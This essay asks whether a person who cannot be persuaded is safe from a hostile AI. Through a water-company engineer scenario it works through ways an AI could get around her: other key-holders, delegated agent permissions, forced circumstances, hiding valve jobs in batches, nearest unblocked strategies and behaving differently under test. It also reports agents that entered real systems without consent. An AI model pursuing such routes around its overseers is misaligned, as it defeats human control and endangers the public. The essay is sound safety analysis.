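The people harmed by a large data breach may never have heard of the company that lost their records. Hardly any patients, for example, choose the company that handles their doctors' bills. In February 2024, criminals attacked one such company, Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims. The US health department's *Change Healthcare Cybersecurity Incident Frequently Asked Questions* reports the company's count of about 192.7 million people affected, more than half the country's population. HealthExec's *Feds make it official* describes the company as the largest business of its kind in the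 United States and adds that most Americans have a record somewhere on its network.

The FBI counted 3,963 complaints about data breaches for 2025, with losses of $435 million, and 67,456 about breaches of personal data, with losses of $1.3 billion. Both counts leave out victims who didn't complain. The FBI also files each complaint under a single type of crime, so money that criminals later stole using leaked details may appear under another type.

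The same figures give the objector some support, though. Investment fraud cost people $8.6 billion in 2025, about two-fifths of all the losses in the report and nearly 500 times as much as SIM swapping. Its victims choose to send the money after someone has deceived them, so a person nobody could fool would escape the most expensive kind of internet crime. But these totals reflect what pays best for human criminals, who can pick the easiest people to fool, so they are a poor guide to what an AI would do if it wanted something from one person who couldn't be fooled.

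### Other people who hold the same power

Terpin's thief needed only one of the many employees who could move a phone number. The 2014 forum thread *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* quotes an old scenario of Yudkowsky's that uses the same idea. An AI that can act only through a computer needs someone to do a physical job, and anyone online will do if they can be "paid, blackmailed, or fooled". The AI has billions of people to choose from, so one refusal hardly matters. But perhaps only five people can connect the valves, so each refusal removes a fifth of the AI's options.

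The people who share a power may also care less about how others use it. The engineer knows that an open valve can endanger a street of houses, but someone on the manufacturer's help desk may not. EPIC argues that phone companies have done little about SIM swapping because the losses fall on their customers. Cavaglieri (2026), in *Mobile networks must step up to prevent Sim-swap fraud*, an article for the British consumer group Which?, also blames the companies' weak checks.

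A company can reduce the number of people who hold a power, but this can also obstruct legitimate requests. The US telecoms regulator, the FCC, weighed this drawback in *Protecting Consumers from SIM-Swap and Port-Out Fraud* (2023), noting that the vast majority of requests to move a number are legitimate and that customers who lose service may be unable to call for help in an emergency. Its rules require phone companies to confirm a customer's identity by secure methods before moving a number, but let the companies choose the methods.

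The FCC also decided that customers should be able to lock their accounts against such changes, although it delayed several of the new provisions indefinitely when it published them. With a lock, a customer refuses once, and the phone company's systems then block every later request. This works only if no employee can override the lock. Terpin's longer code and the warning on his file had a similar purpose, but they failed because one employee could bypass them.

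### Machines that act for a person

Banks pay standing orders without asking the account holder each month, and phones install updates overnight. In both cases a machine acts on a decision the person made earlier. An AI agent can do the same with work that used to need a person's judgement. If the engineer lets an agent manage maintenance through her account, it may take hundreds of actions under that one decision.

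Suppose one of those actions connects the valves. She decided that the agent could manage maintenance, but she may never have considered whether that included control of the valves. If her permission allowed the action only because nobody had thought to exclude it, the agent has bypassed her on the valves, even though she made the broader decision about maintenance.

Delegation like this reduces the number of results that need a new human decision. If she used to approve 50 changes a day and the agent now handles 45, her resistance to persuasion can protect only the other five. That may be enough if those five include everything dangerous. The company could require her approval for any change that would be hard to undo, but then someone has to sort the changes in advance. If software does the sorting, it also determines which changes she can refuse.

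An outside adversary may now try to fool the agent instead of her. This isn't always worse, since an agent doesn't get tired at the end of a shift. But lying worked well on the AI agents that Smith, Guo and colleagues tested. Either way, the company would be relying on the agent's resistance instead of hers.

If the agent itself is the adversary, it may not need to fool anyone. The AI-box game begins with the AI locked in, but a company that uses an agent usually gives it accounts on the first day, normally because managers have decided for themselves that this will save time. An agent without the right permissions may still find a way in. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that AI agents under test had entered real organisations' systems without anyone there agreeing to it.

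The engineer can still refuse late by withdrawing a permission, but she has to notice the problem before the agent does something she can't reverse. Permissions that expire every month would at least make her decide again, though she might renew them without much thought if the agent had caused no problems.

### Circumstances that leave one acceptable option

Suppose the water company's AI plans maintenance so well that after a few years the company gets rid of the night crew, who used to work the valves by hand. Then a river floods at two in the morning. The roads are under water and only the AI can move the valves in time, so the engineer gives it control.

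Nobody has lied to her about the flood or threatened her, and giving the AI control may well be right. She makes the decision, so strictly speaking this isn't a bypass, but she has so little real choice that the outcome hardly depends on her. She is in much the same position as the psychiatrist who had to admit a patient she knew was pretending.

The AI may have recommended cutting the crew to gain control of the valves, or only to save money. She can't tell which. If it wanted control, the decision that mattered was her manager's, and he made it in a budget meeting where nobody mentioned the valves. The AI might have persuaded him with accurate figures. Her own resistance to persuasion didn't help, because the AI didn't need to talk to her until the flood.

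She could still keep to a rule of never handing over the valves, and let the houses flood, but it would be better to make sure in advance that she has another acceptable option. The FBI gives similar advice about ransomware, which is software that blocks access to a company's computers until the company pays. It recommends keeping backups offline or at another site, so that the company can restore its files without paying. Without backups, even a company determined to refuse may have to pay. The water company's equivalent is a night crew that it seldom needs, and someone will have to justify the expense every year.

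### Whether the claim is trivial

An objector may reply that this is obvious, since a burglar or a falling roof tile can also injure someone without persuading them of anything. If the claim is only that an AI could also harm people without their agreement, we learn nothing about AI from it. The crimes described above don't answer this objection, because human criminals were already committing them without needing a highly capable AI.

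People in the 2014 thread raised similar complaints. One called the thread a request for "scary stories" and said that a serious analysis would have to start with the AI's technology and goals. Another joked about an AI in 1920 that takes over the world by doing arithmetic over the phone more cheaply than any human clerk. The point was that the AI in such stories succeeds because of the technology, which people could use without an AI.

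These complaints are fair if someone offers the claim as evidence that AI is dangerous. An AI could avoid asking for a person's consent, but this doesn't show that any AI will try to, or that it would succeed. The claim supports a narrower point, that people aren't necessarily safe just because they can't be persuaded.

An AI that has a company's passwords and can write to everyone who works there can do more than talk to one person. People who assume that an AI must persuade someone to get past them are imagining it as a voice in a conversation, which can only talk. That was a fair picture of the AI in the AI-box game.

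The inference works if we add a second premise, that the result can't happen without the person's agreement. To establish that, the engineer would have to look beyond her own character and find out who else can connect the valves, what the agent's permissions cover, and what the company would do in a flood.

Resisting persuasion is still useful even though other routes exist. The victims of investment fraud would have kept their money if they had refused to send it. In the probability example with five routes, perfect resistance to persuasion removed most of the danger when the other routes were weak.

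### The sole key-holder

Suppose the engineer has checked that only she can connect the valves, that no machine can do it on her behalf, and that the company has kept its night crew. The AI then needs her approval, as the agent needed the software maintainer's, and she is right that she can just say no.

Few people are irreplaceable for long, partly because employers try to avoid depending on one person. If a company can't connect its valves while one engineer is on holiday, it has good reason to train a second, even if nobody is attacking it. She may also fall ill, retire or lose her job, and her successor may be easier to persuade. An AI that can't change her mind could wait for her to leave, or give her manager reasons to move her. Her consent is essential only if the company can't give her power to someone else without her agreement.

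Her refusal also prevents only results that depend on her agreement. An AI might want to use the valves to empty a reservoir, for example. If it could empty the reservoir by changing the pumping schedule instead, it would never have to ask her about the valves.

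## Strategies the defender cannot foresee

Suppose the engineer tries to list every way an AI could empty the reservoir. She includes routes through the valves, her colleagues, the manufacturer and the pumping schedule, and finds a defence for each. According to premise 3 of the argument about refusal, her list will leave some routes out, so she can't block them all, and she won't find the missing ones by rereading the list.

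### Narrow and rich domains

In a simple enough game, a defender could list everything her opponent might do. In noughts and crosses, the players can fill the nine squares in at most 362,880 different orders, and someone who knows the basic strategy never loses, even to a superintelligence.

A rich domain is a setting with too many possible strategies to search in full and no known rule that limits what a player can achieve. Chess on the board meets only the first condition, because its rules set limits. For example, even the strongest program can't move a bishop to a square of the other colour. The internet and the human brain seem to meet both conditions.

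An agent is cognitively uncontainable if an observer can't hold all its possible strategies in mind. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, gives the example of a novice playing a powerful chess program. The novice can't imagine every move the program might make, but she knows it won't knock the board over, so the program is uncontainable only within the game. An agent can be uncontainable without being smarter than the observer if it considers strategies that people rarely do.

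Even in a narrow game, knowing every possible move doesn't protect a player from actions outside the game. Yudkowsky imagines a program that can no longer win at noughts and crosses, so it finds a way onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent.

### Predicting a better player

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge wanted to write about the first human with amplified intelligence. When he tried a similar story, his editor, John Campbell, told him that neither he nor anyone else could write it. *Vingean uncertainty* recounts this anecdote and explains the difficulty using Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's every move could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves.

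Its programmers therefore had to give up the ability to predict its exact moves, at least without a machine's help, but they still knew it would try to win. As a program improves, people become more sure of the result even though they are less sure of its next move.

Suppose a novice estimates the probability of each move Deep Blue might make, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks moves at random with those probabilities. She expects the same moves from both programs, but she expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. When Deep Blue makes a move that looks bad to her, she has probably missed its purpose, whereas the same move from RandomBlue probably is bad. The engineer should be similarly wary of a request that looks pointless, provided she already knows that the AI is both capable and hostile. An ordinary AI may just have made the request by mistake.

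Suppose a club chess player has won every game with a particular opening and believes it is unbeatable. A friend tells him that Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, would beat him anyway. The club player asks how, and has an answer to every move the friend suggests. The friend can only say that Carlsen would find something better, which is right even though it sounds evasive.

Chess ratings show why. A player whose opponent is rated *D* points higher has an expected score per game of 1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400)), counting a draw as half a point. Carlsen is rated about 1,200 points above a decent club player, who should therefore expect about one point in a thousand games against him. Carlsen would also do badly against a top program. According to *just how good are modern chess computers*, Stockfish 8 was rated 3,378 in 2016, and by then no human had beaten a top program for almost a decade.

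Yudkowsky's *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (2025) describes a club player, Mr Humman, who gives himself a 40% chance against a visiting master rated 2,400. A neighbour points out that he would need a rating of 2,330 for that. Humman replies that a single number can't describe a chess player, since everyone is better at some things and worse at others. This is close to Pinker's complaint about ranking intelligences. The neighbour answers that ratings work without a number inside anyone's head, because if one player usually beats a second and the second usually beats a third, the first will usually beat the third.

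However, the friend can be confident about Carlsen only because people have recorded a great many chess games, whereas nobody has been rated on getting engineers to open valves. The closest equivalents are experiments like Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison of an AI with elite debaters, but these measured only persuasion. The visiting master in the fable also concedes that Humman could surely teach him many things, though not about chess, because its possibilities "are not as wide as the Earth". The engineer may likewise know things about her waterworks that a cleverer AI doesn't.

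Winning depends on resources as well as skill. Even Magnus Carlsen can't checkmate anyone with only a king, and one sceptic has joked that humanity, which controls nearly the whole planet, must be the Carlsen in this comparison.

### A proof that nobody can predict a superintelligence

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) turns Vinge's point into a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, they could make the same decisions, and so would be as clever as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition cleverer than any person. So nobody can precisely and consistently predict its specific actions, even if they know its goals.

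As Yampolskiy says, the proof leaves open that people might predict the AI's actions better than chance. A novice can't foresee Carlsen's whole game, but she can usually foresee that if her queen takes his, he will capture it in return. People might also predict the results of the AI's actions, or rule some results out. Yampolskiy quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who thinks a superintelligence's values would reveal a lot about what it would eventually do, and the physicist Michael Nielsen, who suggests using the laws of physics to rule out possibilities.

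The engineer doesn't need to know the AI's exact actions, only whether the reservoir will still be full on Monday. Yampolskiy cites work by the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld on simulated processes whose details nobody can work out without running them. They found that some of these processes are predictable on a larger scale.

Yampolskiy concludes that AI can be made safer but never perfectly safe. The proof alone doesn't rule out perfect safety, because a system can be safe even if nobody can predict it. Deep Blue's programmers, for example, didn't know its next move, but they could be confident that it would be a chess move.

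### Plans an observer wouldn't recognise

Sometimes an observer can't recognise a good strategy even after seeing the plans. Suppose someone asks a tenth-century builder how people a thousand years later will cool their houses. He might suggest building somewhere colder, or diverting a stream through the house. An air conditioner compresses a gas, which heats it, lets the heat escape outdoors, and then lets the gas expand, which cools it. If the builder saw the plans for one, he wouldn't expect it to cool anything, because he doesn't know how pressure affects temperature or that electricity can drive a motor.

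Yudkowsky calls an agent strongly uncontainable if it can use facts that the observer doesn't know to form strategies the observer wouldn't recognise in advance as successful. If an AI were strongly uncontainable for the engineer, she could read its maintenance plan line by line and approve it because she saw nothing in it that could move water.

Some people expect a superintelligence to find strategies that a defender cannot foresee. They argue that people in the tenth century could not have anticipated the twentieth, despite having much the same brains as people born later, and that it would be surprising if ours were the first generation to know all the laws that matter. Sceptics reply that some subjects are understood well enough to rule things out. Chemists can be confident that no mixture of ordinary, non-radioactive chemicals will turn lead into gold, however clever the person mixing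 them.

Our understanding of human psychology seems closer to tenth-century physics than to modern chemistry. People have found many surprising ways to influence one another, and there are probably more to find. But a surprising influence needn't be powerful. For example, few people would have predicted that the altered omelette pictures could influence anyone, but their effect was slight.

The builder also had defences despite his ignorance. He could notice the room getting colder, and he wouldn't have needed any physics to refuse to let anyone install a machine he didn't understand.

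### Winning at chess without playing better chess

Yudkowsky listed ways to win a real game of chess. A player could choose a move especially likely to fool her particular opponent. She could also annoy him, bribe him with sweets or with wins in later games, drug him, shoot him, or switch the pieces while he looks away. She could bribe the referees, or sabotage the cameras to make it look as if he had cheated.

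The later items on the list are more extravagant. An AI might force badly designed circuits to act as a radio, get onto the internet and build a cleverer agent, which would then rearrange the universe to look as if the AI had won. The last item is to achieve the purpose of winning in some entirely different way.

Being good at chess protects the opponent from almost nothing on this list. But a person wrote the list, and tournament organisers already use referees and cameras to guard against several of the items. People can foresee and block the early ones, so these count slightly against premise 3.

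The last item is harder to block because it depends on why the player wants to win. She could steal the prize money if that is what she wants, or she might do better to lose graciously if she wants to impress someone in the audience. An opponent who doesn't know her reason can't tell what else he should be guarding. The engineer has the same problem if she guards the valves without knowing that the AI wants an empty reservoir.

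Yudkowsky proposed that people should assume at least a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence is uncontainable, unless its options are as simple as reporting which mathematical statements have proofs. He left open whether anyone could reasonably be closer to 20% or 80% confident of having contained an AI inside a sealed computer under the best conditions. A one-in-three chance is worrying, but it falls well short of showing that there is always a way past the defences.

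### Forbidding one method at a time

Suppose the engineer discovers that the AI has been slipping valve jobs into long batches at the end of her shift, and forbids this. The AI presumably chose that method because it worked better than the others, and a method that differs only slightly will probably work almost as well. It could send a long batch just after lunch instead. If she forbids long batches, it could send several short ones. Writers on AI use the term "nearest unblocked strategy" for the closest option that a ban doesn't cover.

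They first described the problem for developers who try to correct an AI by penalising each bad behaviour they see. It arises under three conditions: the AI chooses actions for their results, the domain is too rich for anyone to describe every similar action, and the ban fails to capture everything that people dislike about the behaviour. Noughts and crosses doesn't meet the second condition, so a ban on playing in the centre works because no other square is almost the centre.

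Eurisko, an early AI program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, found strategies that the organisers of a naval wargame had not foreseen. The rules made each player hold back part of the fleet as fuel ships. Eurisko suggested using warships as the fuel ships, so that damaged ships at the front could swap places with fresh ones at the back. The organisers changed the rules for 1982 to slow the swap down. According to Lenat, the changes created more loopholes than they closed. One of them favoured a ship that sank itself when damaged, so that it wouldn't slow the fleet. This happened even though Eurisko was far less intelligent than the organisers and they could see exactly what it had done.

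How much a ban helps depends on how good the AI's best remaining method is. Suppose the AI has a single attempt and its methods have success rates of 30%, 29%, 28% and so on. Forbidding the best ten lowers its chance of success only to 20%. If the second-best method instead had a success rate of 3%, forbidding just the best one would lower the chance from 30% to 3%. The engineer probably can't tell which situation she is in until she has tried a few bans.

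Correcting faults one at a time has often worked. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, point out that people made cars and planes much safer by testing successive versions and fixing what went wrong. They say OpenAI made its language models far more controllable in the same way, without discovering any single solution. This is good evidence that the method works on faults people can see and survive. The evidence is weaker for an AI that looks for weaknesses in a defence, because that AI, unlike a car or a plane, would search for new ones after people fixed the old ones.

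The researcher Stuart Armstrong has suggested a different use for bans, as examples from which an AI can infer a more general rule. In his example, a cleaning robot rushes its work and breaks a white vase, so its owner forbids it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one, and later a red one. Armstrong would have the robot work out what the bans have in common and stop breaking vases, so that the owner doesn't have to ban every colour. One reader remarked that a child told off for breaking a white vase doesn't conclude that he may break the others. Armstrong hoped that, with enough varied examples, an AI could infer quite distant rules, such as not imprisoning small children.

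Armstrong himself asked whether an AI might learn to manipulate people instead. His method suits an AI trying to do what its owner wants, but an AI working against the engineer might also infer the general rule behind her bans and use it to predict which requests would make her suspicious.

She can generalise too, though. After the second or third trick with batches, she might notice that they all depend on her approving valve jobs from a queue. She could then rule that nobody approves a valve job except at the Tuesday meeting, with the drawings on the table. This would stop timing tricks she has never thought of. She could go further and forbid the AI everything except a short list of actions. She wouldn't need to foresee its methods, but she would lose any useful action she had forgotten to list. The list could also fail if the AI found a way to empty the reservoir using only permitted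 actions, such as ordinary changes to the pumping schedule.

### Things that sounded impossible

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superintelligence would kill everyone. A 2026 dialogue, which began as material discarded from the book, is set as a quiz show in which a sceptic and a computer security veteran answer questions about what a superintelligence could do.

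The host first asks whether a superintelligence could learn a device's secret encryption key by pointing a video camera at its power light. The sceptic says obviously not, and the veteran gives it a 10% chance for a randomly chosen device. Human researchers have already recovered a 378-bit key from a Samsung phone by filming the power light on a pair of speakers plugged into the same USB hub.

The host later asks about a computer with no wireless hardware, ports, lights or speakers. Researchers have shown that such a machine can still send data by radio to a nearby mobile phone. The host also asks how small a solar-powered factory could be and still copy itself from raw materials. The sceptic guesses about ten metres across, but some algae are little more than a thousandth of a millimetre across and can copy themselves in about six hours.

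Suppose a computer has checked a valid proof that a program will never write to a certain part of its memory. The proof covers all the other software and the layout of every transistor. Not even a superintelligence can break the laws of mathematics, but the program could still change that memory if the transistors don't behave as the proof assumes. Researchers have found that software can physically disturb some memory chips, and so change data that it has no permission to write.

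A general defence usually depends on assumptions. A steel door protects a householder only if nobody else has a key and the wall is as strong as the door. The engineer's rule about Tuesday meetings assumes that nobody can open the valves without an approved job. She may overlook an assumption, but checking a short list of them is much better than checking an endless list of tricks.

The host in the dialogue also asks whether a superintelligence could cross astronomical distances much faster than light. This time the sceptic says that nobody can know the limits of future technology, while the veteran says it is impossible, and the host agrees with the veteran. The veteran cites physics and the lack of any sign of alien civilisations, since even one expanding species that could travel so fast should have reached us by now.

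Several readers objected to the second reason because the sky would also look empty if intelligent life were extremely rare. This objection seems right, so the answer probably has to rest mainly on physics. But the answer does show that people who stress how surprising a superintelligence could be can also accept that some things would be impossible for it.

The quiz is a biased sample of clever ideas, because its writer chose successes and nobody publishes a list of the many attacks that sounded impossible and were. The successes also needed favourable conditions. The camera trick took about an hour of continuous use of the key, and the radio signal needed someone with a modified phone close by. These examples are good evidence that non-experts are unreliable judges of what is impossible in computer security, but weaker evidence about attacks on people. The quiz's last question is about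 what a superintelligence could do by talking to someone, but it refers to the AI-box game, an experiment that has produced little evidence.

### From "I can't think of a way" to "there is a way"

The engineer's failure to think of another route is evidence that none exists, but how strong that evidence is depends on how good she is at finding routes. Suppose she starts with a 50% chance that the AI has a route she hasn't blocked, and that she would find such a route with probability *f* if it existed. If she finds nothing, then by Bayes' rule the chance that a route exists is (1 − *f*) / (2 − *f*).

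If she would find nine routes in ten, the chance falls from 50% to 9%. If she would find only one in ten, it falls to 47%, so she has learned almost nothing. She might find nine in ten in a narrow domain but only one in ten in a rich one. She can roughly estimate *f* by asking an outside tester to look for routes too. If the tester quickly finds several that she missed, her own search shouldn't reassure her much.

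There may be a way past a person's defences even if she can't think of one, and in a rich domain her failure to think of one is very weak evidence against it. But that failure never raises her estimate that a way exists, whatever the value of *f*. Showing that there is a way requires other evidence, such as a known flaw, a demonstration or a long record of wins like Carlsen's.

Most people in most workplaces can't list every route past their defences, so the first half of premise 3 is well supported for them. The second half depends on whether they have a general defence, and few people have one that covers everything they care about.

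### Whether the claim can be refuted

Critics complain that no evidence can refute an appeal to unforeseeable strategies. If the engineer blocks one route, supporters of the argument can say that the AI would use another, and if she asks which, they can say that she couldn't foresee it. A critic quoted in *the unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence*, a forum discussion, makes this charge against theories of AI catastrophe generally, saying that if you "cut off one road", then "a new one will pop up".

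The best-known version of the charge is aimed at a different claim, Yudkowsky and Soares's theory that present training methods will give AIs alien motives. Barnett and colleagues, who founded the AI company Mechanize, say the theory makes no testable predictions about current AIs and that its supporters reinterpret it whenever new evidence arrives. They add that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe this without specific evidence.

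The cookie example works well against someone who infers that an AI is hostile merely because it could be. But if the office did have a poisoner, it would be sensible to worry about more than the cookies, so the example has less force against the argument about refusal, which is about what would stop an AI that is hostile.

Defenders of the argument have given several answers to the charge that it is unfalsifiable. One reader of the essay by Barnett and colleagues, replying to a repost on the Effective Altruism Forum, said that some dangers may not appear until AIs are very capable, so people have to reason about them before there is much to observe. Others say that a theory is unfalsifiable only relative to a rival that makes the same predictions, and then the rival is unfalsifiable too. The philosopher of science John Norton argues more generally, in *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate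 Science from Pseudoscience*, that evidence supports claims in complicated ways that no single test can replace.

These answers show that a claim can be true, or deserve some belief, even if it is hard to test. They don't justify great confidence in it. The objector's claim that nobody could ever get past him is bolder in one respect, because a single successful attack would refute it, while no number of failed attacks would refute the claim that some route exists.

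Supporters can make their own claim testable by naming in advance an AI, a result, a set of defences and a time limit, and saying how likely the AI is to succeed. Suppose they say 90% and the objector says 10%. Each independent success should then multiply the odds in favour of their figure over his by nine, and each independent failure should divide them by nine. Supporters would also have to say beforehand how capable the AI needs to be. Otherwise they could explain every failure by saying that a cleverer AI would have succeeded, as they could after the maintainer turned away Mythos 5 in July 2026.

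## What capability does not supply

Premise 4 of the argument about refusal is that a highly capable optimiser can find a route that is still open and carry it out. For this to be true of the engineer's reservoir, an open route must exist, and the AI must be able to discover it from the information it has, have the resources to carry it out, and finish before someone intervenes. If each of these four conditions has an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the AI succeeds 41% of the time. If greater capability lets it always discover a route when there is one, its chance rises only to 51%, because the other three conditions are as uncertain as before.

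A cleverer AI would probably do better on some of the other conditions too. For example, it might earn the money it needs or work faster than anyone can react. People who accept that an AI could be far more intelligent than any human still disagree about how much that intelligence would help.

### Whether there is a route to find

Katja Grace, in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), uses "headroom" for how far anyone could improve on human performance at a task. Some tasks have very little. A machine can't solve a Rubik's cube much more reliably than the best people, and an AI probably can't forecast the weather much further ahead than meteorologists can. Contests usually have more headroom, because a player only has to be better than the opponent. Getting past a defender is a contest, so this difference favours premise 4.

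Grace guesses that there is a lot of headroom in the tasks that matter, but says this isn't obvious. If there were little headroom, she suggests, people might be only slightly easier to predict and manipulate than they are now, and much better advertisements might soon meet much better resistance.

### Predicting what a person will do

Even if there is a way past a person's defences, the AI may be unable to tell that it would work, because most plans depend on how people react. Some things can't be predicted for long, however clever the predictor. Jeffrey Heninger gives the example of pinball in *You can't predict a game of pinball*, written for AI Impacts.

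Heninger imagines a ball bouncing without friction between three round disks, each with a radius of 2 cm and at least 5 cm from the others. If the ball hits a disk slightly to one side of where the player intended, the curved surface faces a slightly different way at that point, and the ball's new direction is wrong by twice the difference. The error grows as the ball travels to the next disk. If the ball was off by a small distance *e* before the bounce, the disks have radius *R* and the gap between them is *L*, then it is off by at least 2*Le*/*R* when it arrives. With these figures that is 5*e*, so each bounce makes the error at least five times larger.

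After 12 bounces the error has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, so an error the width of an atom has become 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so the player can't tell whether the ball will hit the next disk. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from aiming more precisely than the width of an atom. A player who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre loses track of it after about three bounces, so aiming a million times more precisely adds only eight or nine more. Physicists call a system chaotic when tiny differences grow like this.

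It is less clear how far this applies to a person. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reviews evidence at scales from single nerve cells to traffic jams, and finds that both chaotic and orderly behaviour are possible at almost all of them. The retina, for example, responds regularly to a light flashing fewer than nine times a second, but chaotically to one flashing more than 15 times a second. Recordings of the brain during epileptic seizures clearly show chaos, but researchers disagree about recordings of normal brain activity. The review concludes that nobody could completely predict or control a human brain.

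But an AI that wants a valve job approved doesn't need to predict the engineer completely. Forecasters know that January will be colder than July, even though they can't say whether it will rain on a particular day next month. AI Impacts accepts that people can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system when they can't predict its exact course. Similarly, the AI could learn that the engineer skims requests at the end of a shift, even if it doesn't know what she will be thinking about on Friday.

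Unpredictability is a bigger obstacle to a plan that needs a long chain of particular reactions. Suppose ten people in turn must each react as the AI expects, and each has a 90% chance of doing so. A plan fixed in advance works 35% of the time. If the AI can see each reaction and retry once after a failure, each step works 99% of the time and the whole plan works 90% of the time, even though the AI is no better at predicting people. But failures can alert people, and if half the failures lead someone to shut the AI down before it can retry, the plan works 57% of the time.

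Heninger's critics emphasize this kind of correction. In a LessWrong discussion of *You can't predict a game of pinball*, one reader argued that fast enough control can make up for poor predictions. Fusion experiments, for instance, use simple high-speed systems to hold a chaotic plasma that would otherwise escape within milliseconds. Heninger says that professional pinball players avoid the chaotic part of the board by catching the ball and aiming it at ramps that bring it back. The reader added that someone who only wanted a high score could guide the ball with magnets, pay a professional to play, or glue false numbers over the display. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that the argument proves too much, since people live among chaotic systems and still carry out plans.

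The critics are right that chaos sets no general limit on what an AI could achieve. But according to *Chaos in Humans*, anyone controlling a chaotic system has to correct it faster than the errors grow, using the same sort of signal as the disturbances. If the disturbances begin with atoms inside the engineer's brain, an AI that sends her emails can't correct them. It has a better chance if the disturbances mostly come from her surroundings, especially if it runs her work queue and sees what she does every few minutes.

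An AI that knows her only from documents can't correct its mistakes at all. Another LessWrong reader compared learning from human writing to playing pinball by telling someone else when to press the flipper. This is Pinker's point about observation again. Jakub Kraus reports Yudkowsky and Soares's reply in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), a review of their book. They expect a superintelligence to learn far more from existing observations than people have, and to design its technology to work despite any remaining uncertainty.

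The paper was about biochemistry, but an AI could handle uncertainty about people in the same way. If it can't tell which of five contractors would take a bribe, it could approach all five. It would then need more money, and any of the five could report it.

### Starting without a queen

Chess offers a way to measure how far skill makes up for a lack of resources, because the stronger player can start with fewer pieces. Developers of Leela Chess Zero, a free chess program, have made versions specifically for playing with this handicap.

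In March 2026 the grandmaster Larry Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to come out ahead over 30 games in a row against one of these versions. It started without its queen, and its opponent gave up only a knight. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), the program scored over 86% in the first 300 games, most of which gave each player three minutes. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move. Strong players played more than 400 games at this speed, but only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best fast-chess players, came out ahead, by 20 to 14. Players who beat the program needed more than 70 moves on average.

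Human players do much better with more time. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes slow games in which players had an extra rook and 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move. The program won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 against players with an average rating of 2,166, the result expected of someone rated about 2,320 playing without a handicap. In fast games with the same handicap against grandmasters from the world's top 50, it performed like someone rated about 2,910. The extra time therefore lowered the program's performance by about 600 rating points.

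Leela Chess Zero estimates that a player rated about 2,400 would break even in slow games if given an extra rook. With equal pieces, that player would be expected to score about one point in 300 games against a program rated 3,400, according to the rating formula. An extra rook and enough time to think can therefore turn almost certain defeat into an even match.

The handicap a strong human needs has been growing, however. *Search-contempt* (2025) reports that before 2023 even the best programs, when starting a piece down, couldn't consistently beat players rated above 2,000. They have improved since then partly because developers trained them for this task. Earlier versions got worse at it when they calculated ahead beyond a certain point, because they began to play like the strongest ordinary programs. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler explains that a player who starts a piece down has to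 create tension, which matters much more than finding the best moves and often means giving up more material. An AI that is better than anyone at planning maintenance might likewise be poor at getting past an engineer until it has practised doing so.

The humans also had to use their advantage well. Nobody in Jerusalem won with an accuracy score below 97%, as measured by a chess program, and some players lost with scores of 90% or more. The engineer starts with control of the valves but could lose it through one careless approval.

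Chess may understate what a capable AI could do, because a program that is missing pieces can make up for them only through legal moves, such as capturing pieces or promoting a pawn to a queen. An AI that lacks money or a password can look for them anywhere, and it could also look for allies.

But chess may also overstate what such an AI could do. A chess program sees the whole board and loses nothing if it is beaten. The Leela versions that start with a handicap had played over a million games by December 2025, while an AI caught offering a bribe may never get another attempt. A chess player also has to move on his turn and can't ask for help, whereas the engineer can leave the valves shut and phone a colleague.

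### Weak programs that beat a strong one

Chess ratings suggest that a much weaker player has almost no chance with equal pieces, but there is an exception in the board game Go. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, which plays Go far better than any human. Their program lost easily to human amateurs but won more than 97% of its games against KataGo.

The attacking program beat KataGo, a Go program, with a trick that would fail against most people. It let KataGo build a ring of stones and then slowly surrounded the ring, and KataGo didn't respond until it was too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player who worked on the research, learned the trick and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program.

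In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three ways to repair KataGo: training it on examples of the trick, training it over many rounds against new attackers, and building it with a different kind of neural network. Some of the resulting versions resisted the old attack, but newly trained attackers beat all of them, mostly with variations on the ring.

These results support both sides of the argument about refusal. If a program that plays better than any human can have a serious weakness that its developers struggle to repair, people who feel secure may well have weaknesses too. But a highly capable AI may well have them too, and an opponent that is weaker overall may be the one to exploit its weaknesses.

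Wang and colleagues could find the weakness because they had a fixed copy of KataGo, which they could play as often as they liked. The water company's AI has no such copy of the engineer. Its developer, however, could put copies of the AI through thousands of invented situations to find out when it makes mistakes or reveals what it is doing, much as AISI's researchers did when they replayed the July incident. This works less well if the AI recognises a test and behaves differently, a problem that didn't arise with KataGo.

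### Capability and power

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish an AI's capability from its power, by which they mean the ability to change one's surroundings. People today are biologically similar to people who lived before farming, but they can alter the climate because they have better knowledge and tools. The essay argues that society can therefore limit AI's power even as its capability grows.

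Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The charity experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues hardly tests that prediction, because the donations were small.

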